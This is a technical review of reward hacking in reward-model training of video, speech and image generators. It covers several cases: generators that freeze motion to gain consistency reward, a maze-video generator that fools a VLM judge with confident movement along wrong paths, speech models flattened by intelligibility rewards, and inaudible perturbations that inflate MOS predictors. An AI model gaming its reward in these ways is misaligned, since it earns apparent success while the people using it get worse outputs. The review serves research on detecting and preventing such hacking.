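A frozen video is perfectly consistent from frame to frame, so a reward for consistency can encourage stillness. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, tested this on 120 edited videos. They made three copies of each video with less motion. One showed every second frame twice, one showed every fourth frame four times, and one repeated the first frame throughout. Choosing at random among the original and its three copies would rank a copy highest in 75% of cases. VideoReward's motion score did so in 98% of cases, which shows that it favours stillness, while its total score did so in 76%, about the rate expected by chance. In a separate study, 25 raters preferred the original to each of the two milder kinds of copy in at least 96% of votes.

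In IsoVRBench, however, the same motion score usually favoured the original video over a version that held each frame much longer, making the movement visibly jump. VideoReward may penalise jumps without penalising a lack of movement.

Generators can exploit this weakness. Li, Gao and colleagues trained two generators using the gradients of different rewards and measured how the amount of motion changed.

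| Reward | UniVideo | CogVideoX-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of automatic metrics, including consistency | −61% | +19% |
| VideoScore | −21% | −42% |
| Reward based on optical flow (estimated pixel movement) | −35% | −88% |
| Their own motion-aware reward model | +1% | +9% |

Motion fell in five of the six runs that used existing rewards. But only one of those rewards, VideoScore, is a reward model trained on human judgements, and the CogVideoX-2B figures come from just eight source videos. Some of the lost motion may also have been unwanted flicker. Li, Gao and colleagues saw no comparable loss of motion when they only selected among finished videos.

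Their own reward model receives the differences between neighbouring frames as an extra input. It learns to prefer the original video to copies with less motion, and also to copies with random shaking so that it doesn't simply reward movement. Without the extra input, it was no better than chance at detecting the mildest loss of motion. Training with this reward model kept UniVideo's motion steady, but the automatic measure of fit to the prompt didn't improve, so training may have changed that generator very little.

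*CoRe* (2026) provides the clearest case of a generator gaining reward as its videos lose motion. It trained a video generator using a frozen reward model that scores latents. Over 1,000 steps, the reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742, while a standard measure of how much the videos move fell from 68.1 to 27.8. Image quality also fell, from 67.9 to 64.2. Halfway through, the reward model scored generated videos well above real ones. This run also included ordinary training on real videos to limit how far the generator drifted. Without that training, the videos began to blur around step 15 and had collapsed by step 100.

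Image reward models can cause the same problem because they don't measure motion. In *Reward-Forcing* (2026), applying ImageReward to randomly chosen frames lowered the measured motion by more than 10 percentage points, so the team preferred to score only the last frame. According to Li, Gao and colleagues, the developers of the generator LongCat-Video also reported static videos after training on rewards. Several teams have seen this effect in different generators, so loss of motion is clearly a risk of training on current rewards. The size of the effect in a given run is much harder to predict, as the range from −88% to +19% shows.

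VideoReward's developers report a more ambiguous case. After training with one version of their method, the generator beat the original 91% of the time on motion quality and 88% on visual quality, but only 28% on fit to the prompt. They call this reward hacking. The generator may have learned to make calmer videos, since Li, Gao and colleagues found that freezing a video raised VideoReward's motion score and lowered its prompt score. VideoReward supplied both the training labels and these win rates, so the figures don't measure what viewers would have thought. A version with a constant KL weight beat the original generator on all three qualities.

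Convincing movement can also earn a video a high reward when what it shows is wrong. In *Wan-R1* (2026), a generator had to make videos of a figure finding its way through a maze, and a VLM judged whether it had succeeded. The generator learned to show the figure moving smoothly and confidently along the wrong path, and the VLM scored these videos highly. Training was stable when the reward instead measured how much of the path was correct.

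## How is speech judged, and what do speech rewards miss?

Speech researchers usually measure quality by the mean opinion score (MOS), the average of listeners' ratings, or by a neural network's prediction of that score from the recording alone. UTMOS predicts how natural speech sounds, while DNSMOS predicts the quality of speech after software has removed background noise. Researchers use such predictors to compare systems and, according to *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?* (2026), increasingly to train speech generators.

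Ratings from different tests aren't comparable, because listeners use the scale differently and because ratings also depend on which other recordings are in the test. A voice rated 4 among crackling phone calls may be rated 3 among studio recordings.

Average ratings are noisy even within one test. In BVCC, a widely used collection of rated speech, eight people rated each recording. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the average of eight has a standard error of 0.35, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.5. A recording that is truly 0.2 points better than another would get a lower average about a third of the time.

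### Old ratings as pairs

Cao and colleagues turned old ratings into preference pairs by pairing recordings only within the same collection and counting the one with the higher MOS as preferred. They took 55,333 training pairs from five collections, which cover phone calls, singing, noise removal and synthetic speech, and kept a sixth for testing.

They then fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio, a language model that takes sound as input, in three forms. The first outputs only a score and was right on 80% of test pairs. The second describes the recording's noise, distortion, continuity and naturalness before scoring it, and reached 78.8%. The third receives both recordings of a pair, compares them in writing and scores each. Its best version reached 78.1%.

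Training on pairs also worked better than training on the ratings themselves. When the first form learned to predict each MOS directly, its accuracy was 75.8%, and on the unfamiliar sixth collection it was 5.5 points less accurate than the version trained on pairs. UTMOS also transferred badly. It was right on 86.7% of the BVCC pairs, probably because its developers trained it on BVCC, but on only 61% to 73% of the pairs from each of the other collections.

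Cao and colleagues' figures don't fully support their conclusion that most models judge synthetic speech less well than human speech. The best model scored 76.8% on SOMOS, a collection of synthetic speech, but 85.7% on BVCC, which is also mostly synthetic. The systems in SOMOS all imitate one speaker and share the component that produces the final sound, so its recordings probably differ less in quality than BVCC's.

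Accuracy depends heavily on how far apart the two recordings' ratings are. On the pairs with the closest ratings, even the best model was wrong at least 40% of the time. Some of those errors are probably in the labels, since noisy averages often put two similar recordings in the wrong order. Giving the third form of model a larger reward for correct answers on close pairs raised its accuracy on them by two or three percentage points, from around 60%. This weakness matters because training usually compares several similar versions of the same sentence.

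### New preference data

In 2025 researchers began collecting large sets of direct comparisons between modern speech generators. For *SpeechJudge*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 69 professional annotators in China compare 99,000 pairs of recordings in Chinese, English or a mixture of the two. The annotators marked whether each recording read the text correctly, then chose the more natural one. They agreed unanimously on only about half of the pairs. When two recordings differed greatly in intelligibility, that difference tended to determine which one annotators found more natural, so Zhang and colleagues removed such pairs before training their reward models.

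The table compares accuracy on Cao and colleagues' pairs with accuracy on 1,000 SpeechJudge pairs that the annotators agreed on. The models in the last two rows learned from the training data that goes with each test.

| Model | Cao and colleagues' pairs | SpeechJudge pairs |
|---|---|---|
| UTMOS | 68.2 | 53.7 |
| DNSMOS | – | 57.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, not fine-tuned | 60.2 | 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.3 | 66.5 |
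| Reward model that outputs only a score | 80.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward model that compares in writing | 78.1 | 77.2 |

UTMOS's accuracy is close to chance on speech from modern generators, even though these pairs were clear enough for people to agree on. The two studies reach different conclusions about whether written comparisons help. The SpeechJudge model that writes comparisons was also trained on explanations from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, and taking a vote over ten attempts raised its accuracy to 79.4%. It still sometimes favours a clean but robotic recording over a livelier one with a little noise.

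Zhang and colleagues also trained a small speech generator with this reward model. Listeners rated the result 0.25 ± 0.09 points more natural than the original. A version trained on an older set of pairs, which concerned only intelligibility, gained 0.18 ± 0.07 points. Given these margins of error, the experiment doesn't show that the naturalness reward was better.

Smaller sets of human judgements can also be useful. In *SpeechCritic*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had native Japanese speakers compare Japanese versions of English recordings, and used 315 of these comparisons to calibrate acoustic measurements, such as how far a recording's timing departs from the original. Gemini 3.1 Pro then labelled more than 10,000 further pairs with the measurements as hints, and a smaller model was trained on its labels. One version of that model was right on 87% of test pairs when all three listeners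 agreed, but on only 55% when they split two to one. Low accuracy on split pairs is unsurprising, because one changed vote would reverse the right answer.

Other work extends what reward models cover. *UniSRM* (Wang, Yang and colleagues) proposes a single model for many speech tasks, and *SDiaReward* (Lu, Wang and colleagues) collected preferences over whole spoken dialogues.

### GSRM: from vowels to a score

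Shen and colleagues at Meta built GSRM, a reward model that scores how human a conversational voice sounds. They prepared its training data and trained it in five steps.

1. Software aligns each recording with its transcript and finds where every vowel begins and ends. Vowels carry most of the information about pitch and rhythm.
2. It measures each vowel's length, its average pitch and loudness, how much these vary, and whether the pitch rises or falls. It converts the numbers into words such as "low" or "very high".
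3. GPT-4o uses the transcript and these measurements to write notes on each sentence, including its likely context, its strengths and its faults.
4. GPT-4o receives the notes together with the listeners' ratings and writes an explanation of the ratings.
5. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B learns to produce the notes, the explanation and the ratings from the recording alone.

The ratings cover qualities such as intonation and pacing, and end with an overall score from 1 to 5. In the main tests, Shen and colleagues averaged 16 attempts per recording.

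GSRM's written reasoning doesn't fully explain its scores. In use, GSRM receives only the recording, so it predicts the pitch details in its notes rather than measuring them. GPT-4o also had the correct ratings when it wrote the explanations used in training. In one published example, GSRM rates a voice 3 or higher on all five scaled qualities, including 4 for intonation, and finds no mispronunciation, but gives it 2 overall. That matches the listeners' score, but the reasons given don't support it. The notes do improve accuracy, since leaving them out of training lowered the correlation with listeners' ratings by about 0.08.

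GSRM's scores had a correlation of 0.465 with listeners' average ratings on dialogues from a generator that had supplied none of its training data. UTMOSv2, a newer version of UTMOS, reached at most 0.245. GSRM's correlation was lower, at 0.401, on new dialogues from the generator that had supplied its training data. To measure agreement between people, Shen and colleagues randomly split each recording's listeners into two groups, whose average ratings had a correlation of 0.53.

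Shen and colleagues are too generous to GSRM when they treat 0.53 as an upper limit and describe the model as performing at human level. Each half of the panel has only about three people, so both averages are noisy, whereas GSRM's figure is a correlation with the steadier average of the whole panel. By the standard formula for test reliability, a perfect predictor of the underlying quality would have a correlation of √(2 × 0.53 / 1.53), or 0.83, with the whole panel's average, well above GSRM's.

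GSRM was still useful in training. Shen and colleagues trained a conversational speech model on 9,200 spoken prompts with a group-relative method. The reward was the average of GSRM's ratings for the separate qualities and for the simplicity of the language. People then compared the trained model with the original on 50 prompts, with five raters per prompt. The trained model sounded more natural on 82% of them and less natural on 12%. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but nobody trained the same model on a simpler reward, so we can't tell how much of the gain depends on GSRM's design.

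Shen and colleagues also tried to train GSRM itself by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for scores close to the listeners' ratings. It learned to give nearly every recording the same score, because a score near the average is rarely far from the listeners' rating.

### Three measures in one reward

Many speech generators learn from a sum of automatic measures instead of a single judgement of naturalness. *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025), from the company Inworld, gives a clear example:

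reward = e^(−2.5 × WER) + (similarity + 1) / 2 + (DNSMOS − 1) / 4.

Word error rate (WER) is the number of mistakes per word of text in a speech recogniser's transcript of the recording. Similarity measures how closely the generated voice matches a sample of the voice it should imitate, on a scale from −1 to 1. Each of the three terms lies between 0 and 1. They had equal weight in the experiment, but developers can change the weights.

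Cutting the word error rate from 4% to zero adds 0.095 to the reward, and so does raising DNSMOS by 0.38. A speech generator can therefore offset misread words with cleaner audio, much as an image generator can offset a missing object with a prettier picture.

Inworld's team used group-relative training with eight versions of each sentence, but did not divide by the standard deviation, so small differences between versions were not magnified. They trained three generators on one measure each and a fourth on the sum of the three. Each single-measure generator improved on its own measure, and the fourth improved on all of them. The team concludes that the fourth was better overall, but they report each single-measure generator's results only on the measure it was trained to improve, so readers can't tell whether, for example, training on DNSMOS made the words less clear.

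Between supervised fine-tuning and the finished system, word error rates fell from 7.9% to 6.3% for the smaller TTS-1 model and from 6.9% to 5.1% for the larger one. A blind listening test compared the finished models with competitors' products. Neither comparison shows how reinforcement learning alone would change listeners' opinions of the speech.

The sum has no term for intonation. Nor does the reward in *SwanVoice* (2026), which averages pronunciation accuracy and similarity to the speaker.

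### Clearer words, flatter voice

A monotone voice can be perfectly intelligible. *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (Shin, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) found that a speech generator trained mainly for intelligibility became more monotone. The researchers rewarded a Korean call-centre generator for low character error rates and high likelihood, then had listeners compare the results in pairs.

| Generator | Character errors | Elo rating |
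|---|---|---|
| Starting generator | 2.9% | 1150 |
| Trained on intelligibility and likelihood | 2.2% | 754 |
| The same, with speaker similarity added | 42.6% | 879 |
| Trained on human preferences, round 1 | 5.8% | 1097 |
| Trained on human preferences, round 2 | 3.6% | 1190 |
| Trained on human preferences, round 3 | 3.3% | 1064 |

The first kind of training made the words slightly clearer but the pitch less varied. A gap of 396 Elo points means listeners would choose the starting generator about 91% of the time. Adding speaker similarity to the reward made training unstable, and many recordings continued after the text ended. *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets* (2025) reports the opposite fault, speech that stopped early.

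Rewarding intelligibility may not be the only cause of the flat voice. The paper describes the likelihood term in two ways. If the term measures how probable the generator's own sounds are, it would also favour an average, unvaried delivery. Zhang and colleagues' generator became more natural after training on intelligibility pairs, so training for intelligibility doesn't inevitably make speech less natural. They used a fixed set of pairs, while Shin and colleagues trained their generator for much longer, rewarding new speech as it was produced.

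As an alternative, Shin and colleagues trained directly on people's choices with a form of DPO, the method behind Diffusion-DPO, using 200 new pairs in each round. They say this restored natural intonation, but the training began from the starting generator, not the one whose intonation had become flat, so it avoided the damage rather than repairing it. The best of the three rounds scored only 40 points above the starting generator, equivalent to winning 56% of comparisons, and the other two scored below it. With 596 votes spread over nine systems, this gain could easily be chance.

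### Higher predicted scores, no better speech

Predictors of MOS are easy to fool. *Improving Predicted MOS Scores, Not Perceived Quality* (2026) describes an earlier attack that pushed DNSMOS to a chosen score by adding a sound at least 30 decibels quieter than the speech, or at most about 3% of its amplitude. Listeners couldn't tell the altered recording from the original. Another team raised the DNSMOS score of its own competition entry from 2.83 to 4.18, while its task-specific scores stayed the same. *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?* describes attacks that severely damaged clean speech without lowering its UTMOS score.

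Those attacks altered individual recordings on purpose, but ordinary training on a speech reward can also produce output that listeners like less. In *Post-Training Speech Enhancement Language Models with Perceptual Rewards*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a system that cleans up noisy speech on DNSMOS, UTMOS or word error rate alone, and another version on the sum of all three. Listeners ranked the DNSMOS version last, with an Elo rating of 1335, compared with 1476 for the system before this training and 1571 for the version trained on the sum.

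The test was small, with 21 people judging ten samples each and about 21 votes for each pair of systems. The version trained on word error rate won only 40% of its direct comparisons with the untrained system, yet ranked above it. The last-place result for the version trained on DNSMOS is more convincing, because that version lost every comparison with two of its rivals. Berdoz and colleagues suggest that UTMOS is harder to exploit because it was trained on human ratings, but DNSMOS was also trained on human ratings.

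They also report large gains on standard tests of speech cleaning. Those tests use DNSMOS or a closely related predictor, so they can't show whether the system improved or learned to exploit the predictor.

Reward training can also harm emotional speech. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) report in *RRPO* that a generator trained with the gradient of an emotion reward model learned to produce acoustic artefacts that scored well but made the speech sound worse. With other rewards, *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026) found that training on one measure often raised it at the expense of the others.

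### Loud, wordy and cheerful

Judging speech with a large audio model has other biases. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested six such judges, including two from SpeechJudge, on pairs of recordings that differed in one planned way. The table shows how often, on average, the five judges that compare recordings directly preferred the changed version, and how often human listeners did. A tie counts as half a preference.

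| Change | Audio models | Listeners |
|---|---|---|
| 6 decibels louder | 58% | 61% |
| Same meaning in richer wording | 71% | 55% |
| Happy instead of neutral | 53% | 41% |
| Sad instead of neutral | 40% | 22% |

The paper treats the preference for loudness as a shortcut, because the speech itself is identical. But listeners preferred the louder version at least as strongly, so the models may be reproducing a human bias. Developers can remove the effect of loudness on scores by setting all recordings to the same volume first.

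Adding silence or repeating the words did not help a recording win, so the preference for richer wording isn't simply a preference for length. This preference should do little harm when a generator reads a fixed text, since every version has the same words. A conversational system generates its own words, so training on this preference could make it wordier.

Three of the five models significantly favoured a happy voice over a neutral one, while listeners preferred the neutral voice. This resembles HPSv3's preference for happy faces. However, listeners judged only 15 of these pairs, and the sentences had no context to show which emotion was appropriate. The models' written explanations rarely mentioned the feature that had changed their choice.

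Some of these models may make little use of the sound. *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (2026) cites work in which several audio models kept much of their test score after researchers removed the audio. Shen and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted naturalness better from a written list of acoustic measurements than from the recording, though it predicted it poorly from either.

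### Gender, accent, language and age

In *MOS-Bias*, Ren, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that men in BVCC's listening tests gave higher average ratings than women (2.99 versus 2.89). The gap was 0.17 points for the worst recordings and 0.03 for the best. They trained a predictor on the combined ratings without information about who gave them. Its average squared error was 0.37 against men's ratings and 0.43 against women's, which they take as a sign that it had learned men's standards.

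A simpler possible explanation is that the predictor scores everything slightly too high, which would also bring its scores closer to those of the group that gives higher ratings. Its correlation with the two groups' ratings was almost the same, at 0.81 and 0.80. The effect on training is probably small, because training usually compares versions of one sentence, so a constant difference between men's and women's ratings cancels out.

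Men and women both rated female speakers about 0.14 points higher than male speakers. The female voices may have come from better systems, so this difference doesn't show a bias against male voices.

There seems to be no good study of whether speech reward models give lower scores to particular accents, languages or ages when quality is equal. Accents may be a problem, because Ren and colleagues cite evidence that speech recognisers do worse on some dialects, and a reward based on word error rate counts the recogniser's transcription errors as mistakes in the speech, even if people understand it perfectly. Training on such a reward could push a voice towards the accent that the recogniser transcribes best.

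SpeechJudge's annotators were native Mandarin speakers and agreed with each other less on English than on Chinese. Its English labels may therefore reflect what sounds natural to a fluent second-language listener. The dataset includes accented voices in both languages, so researchers could use it to compare the choices of SpeechJudge's reward models with those of native listeners.

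## Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

The best-supported remedy for reward hacking is to combine a preference reward with explicit checks on each image. Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev this way, and in blind comparisons people rated its images clearly above those of the original model. Using larger reward models, collecting more votes, applying selective penalties and averaging several reward models can also help, but the evidence for each is weaker. None of these studies shows that its remedy also reduces biases of race, gender or attractiveness.

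### Larger reward models

*RewardDance* tested whether larger reward models work better by training models with 1 to 26 billion parameters and using each one to improve the same generators. People scored the images for 240 prompts out of 100 for how well they matched the prompts. The last column of the table shows results for a version of Seedream 3.0 that used the reward model only to choose between candidates during generation.

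| Reward model | Accuracy on 4,000 public pairs | FLUX.1-dev, trained | Seedream 3.0, trained | Seedream 3.0, selection only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.0 | 74.1 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 | 75.1 |
| 2 billion | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 | 76.3 |
| 4 billion | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 | 78.4 |
| 8 billion | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 | 79.3 |
| 26 billion | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 | 80.5 |

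Seedream 3.0 benefited much more from a larger reward model than FLUX.1-dev, which gained only 1.2 points when the reward model grew from 2 billion to 26 billion parameters. But some of Seedream's 3.2-point gain between the 8-billion-parameter reward model and the largest one may come from training on written reasons. The 8-billion-parameter model's score of 81.6 matches that of a version trained without reasons, and adding reasons raised it to 83.6. If the team trained the largest model on reasons too, size accounts for only 1.2 of the 3.2 points.

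RewardDance also claims that large reward models resolve reward hacking. Its evidence is that rewards varied more late in training when the reward model was larger, which the team takes as a sign that the generator was still producing varied images. But reward variance is a poor measure of image variety. The reward is the probability that a new image beats a reference image, so it can't exceed 1. Once nearly every image beats its reference, the rewards cluster just below 1 and their variance falls, even if the images are as varied as before. A reward model with erratic scores would also show high variance even if the images all looked alike. A direct test would compare the images with one another, as Chen and colleagues did when they measured how many styles a generator could still produce.

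The human scores show that training improved how well the images matched the prompt. FLUX.1-dev's GenEval score also rose, from 0.66 to 0.75. But the raters checked for the requested content, so their scores don't measure whether the images became over-saturated or repetitive.

Size alone doesn't seem to be enough. Ban and colleagues' Arena reward model has 27 billion parameters, slightly more than the largest RewardDance model, yet FLUX.2-dev gained almost nothing from training on it alone. The Arena model has a scalar head, which *RewardDance* argues is easier to exploit than the probability of "yes", so a generative reward model might have held up better in the same experiment. The two teams also used different generators and training methods. A more basic objection, from He and colleagues, is that a reward model of any size still has to extrapolate when an image is unlike its training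 data.

### More votes and better prompts

Ban and colleagues got better generators by training the reward model on more votes, but most of the gain came from the first tenfold increase. That increase, to about 100,000 votes, added 7 points to the win rate against the original generator. A further increase of more than fiftyfold added 3.5 points, bringing the win rate to 64.2%, plus or minus about 2.5 points.

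All these runs used the combined reward, so they show that more votes improve that recipe, but not that more votes prevent hacking when preference is the only reward. The preference-only run that failed had used the full set of votes. Other factors matter too. PickScore was trained on more than half a million pairs, but with the same recipe it produced a win rate of 58.1%, lower than the Arena model's after 100,000 votes. The Arena model's larger starting network or more recent images may explain the difference.

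Filtering the training prompts helped more than adding more of them. Training on 100,000 unfiltered Arena prompts gave a result 3.6 points worse than training on 10,000 filtered ones. With PickScore as the preference reward, cutting the filtered set to 1,000 prompts lowered the win rate only from 58.1% to 56.6%, which makes the recipe cheaper to reproduce. However, the filter removed short prompts, prompts in other languages and prompts about obscure people or places. The validation prompts went through the same filter, so the win rates are weak evidence of how the model handles such requests.

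### Combining preference with explicit checks

Adding rewards together doesn't reliably prevent reward hacking. As a baseline, Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev with the reward mixture published with DiffusionNFT. This mixture combines PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP, and adds GenEval and text-rendering rewards at some stages. The trained model won only 29.0% of comparisons with the original generator, a lower share than the version trained on PickScore alone.

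Their own recipe works as follows.

1. The generator makes 24 images for a prompt, and the preference model scores each one.
2. A VLM answers yes/no questions about whether each image contains what the prompt asked for. Another VLM has written these questions in advance, about 18 per prompt. They form a tree, so if a picture has no skulls, the question about whether the skulls are tiny automatically counts as "no". The faithfulness reward is the share of "yes" answers.
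3. If the prompt is strict, the VLM also answers questions about what the image should leave out, which gives a constraint reward.
4. Each reward is put on a common scale by subtracting its average over the whole batch and dividing by its standard deviation.
5. If the VLM detects a known fault, any positive preference reward becomes zero. This is the veto.
6. The rewards are added with equal weights, and DiffusionNFT uses the total to compare images for the same prompt.

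The total is

R = z*_pref + z_faith + g × z_constraint,

where each z is a reward on the common scale and g is 1 for strict prompts and 0 for others. The term z*_pref equals z_pref if the VLM finds no fault, and the smaller of z_pref and 0 if it does.

Without step 4, the reward with the largest spread would dominate. If preference scores had a standard deviation of 3 and faithfulness scores had one of 0.1, a typical difference in looks would count 30 times as much as a typical difference in content. Even on a common scale, an image can make up for missing content by being much prettier.

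The restriction to strict prompts matters because some users welcome additions. A request for a logo with no background is strict, while "cat in red moccasins" leaves nearly every detail unspecified. A VLM labelled about 3,100 of the 10,000 training prompts as strict. On a sample of 400 prompts, its labels matched those of two of the researchers 89.5% of the time. When the constraint reward applied to every prompt, the generator tended to remove harmless detail and leave flat, empty backgrounds.

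The table shows how often each trained version of FLUX.2-dev beat the original, according to two VLM judges.

| Reward | Arena model: Gemini-3.5-flash / GPT-5.4 | PickScore: Gemini-3.5-flash / GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% / 55.7% | 57.7% / 53.7% |
| With constraints on every prompt | 60.5% / 55.6% | 52.0% / 49.9% |
| With constraints on strict prompts only | 64.2% / 56.1% | 58.1% / 61.1% |
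| The same, with the veto | 63.5% / 56.7% | 57.1% / 58.5% |
| The same, with a bonus instead of the veto | 52.6% / 47.3% | 41.9% / 41.1% |
| Average of the strict-only and veto versions | 66.0% / 57.2% | 62.6% / 62.3% |

Faithfulness questions clearly helped, since preference alone had brought no reliable gain. The benefit of limiting constraints to strict prompts is less certain. With the Arena model, it was 3.7 points when measured with Gemini but about half a point when measured with GPT-5.4, and each version was trained only once.

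Two other studies support combining rewards but found the same limit. Liang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval's object checks together with a preference reward and CLIP. Adding a preference reward kept the requested objects and restored the backgrounds that training on GenEval alone had removed. However, the model improved more slowly on each reward. After 300 rounds, the GenEval score was 0.924, compared with 0.976 for GenEval alone, and the HPSv2.1 score was 0.313, compared with 0.364. The shortcuts still returned with long enough training.

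Hong and colleagues also found that combining existing rewards only partly prevented hacking. Adding ArtifactReward, a small reward model trained on a curated set of images to penalise visible flaws, made the images more realistic in several training setups. This makes sense because the existing rewards often failed to distinguish clean images from distorted ones.

### Why a veto beats a bonus

Ban and colleagues targeted garbled text and a drift towards photographs when the prompt asked for another style. Rewarding images for avoiding these faults would have created a new way to earn reward without making a better picture.

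Suppose a generator makes three images of a café table. One is attractive but has garbled writing on a napkin, one is clean but dull, and one is clean and attractive. Their preference rewards are 0.8, −0.6 and 0.8. If a clean image gains 1 point and a faulty one loses 1, the totals are −0.2, 0.4 and 1.8, so the dull image beats the attractive one with the fault only because it is clean. If a veto instead sets the faulty image's reward to 0, the totals are 0, −0.6 and 0.8. The clean, attractive image still comes first, but the dull one comes last.

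The bonus can also grow as the fault becomes rarer. If it goes through step 4 like the other rewards, the gap between a clean image and a faulty one is

1 / √(q(1 − q)),

where q is the share of faulty images in the batch. The gap is 2 when half the images are faulty, 4.6 when 5% are, and 10 when 1% are. By then a single mistake by the fault detector would outweigh almost any difference in looks.

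According to Gemini, the version with the veto won 63.5% of comparisons, the version with the bonus won 52.6%, and the version without any fault detection won 64.2%. The experiment therefore shows that a bonus does harm, but not that a veto improves the images overall. The veto did change why the generator won. Clean text accounted for 9% of its wins, compared with 3% without the veto, and faithfulness accounted for 16%, compared with 9%.

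A veto cancels a gain without imposing a penalty, so in the café example the faulty image still beats the dull one. It also catches only faults that someone has already noticed. Ban and colleagues wrote the two detectors only after auditing failures by hand, and a developer would have to repeat that work whenever training produced a new fault. Whether to apply the detectors must also depend on the prompt, since a photographic look is a fault only if the prompt asks for something else. When the detectors ran on every prompt, the win rate with the Arena model fell from 63.5% to 55.9%, though with PickScore it hardly changed.

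The recipe takes a lot of compute. A run of 150 rounds generates 172,800 images. At 18 questions per image, a 27-billion-parameter VLM has to answer up to about 3 million faithfulness questions. The team used 32 GPUs for FLUX.2-dev and 64 for Ideogram-4.

### Averaging weights and testing with people

The last step of the recipe averages the weights of two generators, one trained with the veto and one without. The two often failed on different prompts. Out of 1,000 validation prompts, one clearly lost to the original generator on 204 and the other on 234, but only 92 of these losses were on the same prompts. The averaged generator won 66.0% of comparisons, more than either generator alone. Averaging two checkpoints from the same run won 64.4%, so most of the small gain seems to come from combining different rewards. Weight averaging adds no computation when generating an image, but it requires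 two training runs.

Ban and colleagues then entered the trained generators on Arena, where visitors compared them blind. FLUX.2-dev's Elo rating rose 69 points, from 1133 ± 14 to 1202 ± 13, which corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons with the original. Without weight averaging the rating was 1190, so the averaging may have made no difference. Ideogram-4 gained about 20 points, equivalent to winning 53% of comparisons, and became the highest-rated open generator on the leaderboard of 4 September 2026.

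This is much stronger evidence than a rise in a learned reward, because people judged the new images. Visitors would have had no reason to prefer images that merely exploited errors in the reward model. But the reward model had learned from Arena's own votes, and the training prompts also came from Arena. The gain therefore shows that the generator suits Arena's visitors, and people with other tastes might see less improvement. Any bias that visitors share with the earlier voters, such as a preference for attractive faces, would raise the rating.

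The team also tested the final version of FLUX.2-dev on 791 prompts from Multimodal RewardBench 2. It beat the original 60.1% of the time, compared with 66.0% on Arena's prompts. The improvement extends beyond Arena's prompts, but a VLM made these judgements, so the question about taste remains open.

### Penalising only suspicious images

An ordinary KL penalty holds the generator back on every image, including those that deserve their high reward. GARDO, the method of He and colleagues, applies the penalty only to images whose reward looks suspicious. To find them, it uses two other reward models, ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic predictor, and calculates

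suspicion = w(training reward) − average of w(other rewards),

where w is the share of images in the batch that an image beats on a given reward. If an image beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 20% and 30% on the other two, its suspicion is 0.95 − 0.25, or 0.70. GARDO starts by penalising the most suspicious 10% of images and adjusts that share as training goes on.

GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current generator when the generator has moved a certain distance from the reference, or after 100 updates. If an image's advantage is positive, GARDO multiplies it by the image's distance from the most similar image in its group, so unusual images count for more only if they are good.

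The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 2,000 updates with GenEval as the reward. The training did not use HPSv3. Variety is the average difference between images for the same prompt.

| Method | GenEval | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| Weak penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the variety weighting | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
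| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO reached the same GenEval score as training without a penalty and avoided most of the damage. The HPSv3 score still fell slightly, so the phrase "without reward hacking" in the paper's title goes too far. The result with DiffusionNFT is more mixed. GARDO raised the HPSv3 score to 12.17 but reduced variety by a third, from 21.8 to 14.6. Training without a penalty lowered the HPSv3 score to 5.66.

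Most of these tests used object checks or text accuracy as the reward, so they are weaker evidence about learned preferences. He et al. also trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2 and report that their method scored higher on other reward models than an ordinary penalty did. But they evaluated the images with reward models rather than human ratings, including the two models they had used to choose which images to penalise.

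Updating the reference model also weakens a protection that the KL penalty normally provides. Suppose the penalty applied to every image and training ran to completion between updates. Each update would then multiply an image's probability by another factor of e^(r/β), and ten updates at β = 1 would give the same result as β = 0.1 with a fixed reference model. In the earlier portrait example, 99.3% of portraits would be warm, compared with 62% without the updates. GARDO may therefore do little to stop a small, consistent preference from dominating the model's output.

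The method adds little computation because the two additional reward models are small. An update took about 49 seconds on eight A800 GPUs, so the 2,000 updates would take about 27 hours. He and colleagues leave open whether the method would be practical for video.

They also tried skipping the division by the group's standard deviation, the step in group-relative training that enlarges tiny differences in score. When training for text accuracy, this gave a final HPSv3 score of 8.32 instead of 8.11, with text accuracy of 0.92 instead of 0.93. The HPSv3 score before training was 9.70, so the change prevented only a small part of the drop.

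### Comparing images in pairs

*Pref-GRPO* (2025) addresses the same enlargement of tiny differences by replacing scores with win rates. A preference model compares the images in a group in pairs, and each image's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. The paper argues that when images are close in quality, a direct comparison is more reliable than the difference between two separate scores.

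This should reduce the effect of random errors, but it may not help with a consistent bias. Suppose a group contains two warm and two cool portraits that are otherwise equally good, and the comparison model always prefers the warm look. Each warm portrait beats both cool ones and wins half its comparisons with the other warm one, so its win rate is 83%, while each cool portrait's is 17%. After division by the standard deviation, the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as when the warm look scored only 0.005 higher. The method helps here only if the comparison model treats nearly equal images as nearly equal.

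Some independent evidence supports pairwise comparisons. In tests by Guo and colleagues, a version of FLUX trained with Pref-GRPO, which uses them, kept most of its ability to make an ugly picture on request, while one trained with DanceGRPO lost much of that ability. The two versions may have differed in other ways, so the pairwise comparisons aren't necessarily the reason.

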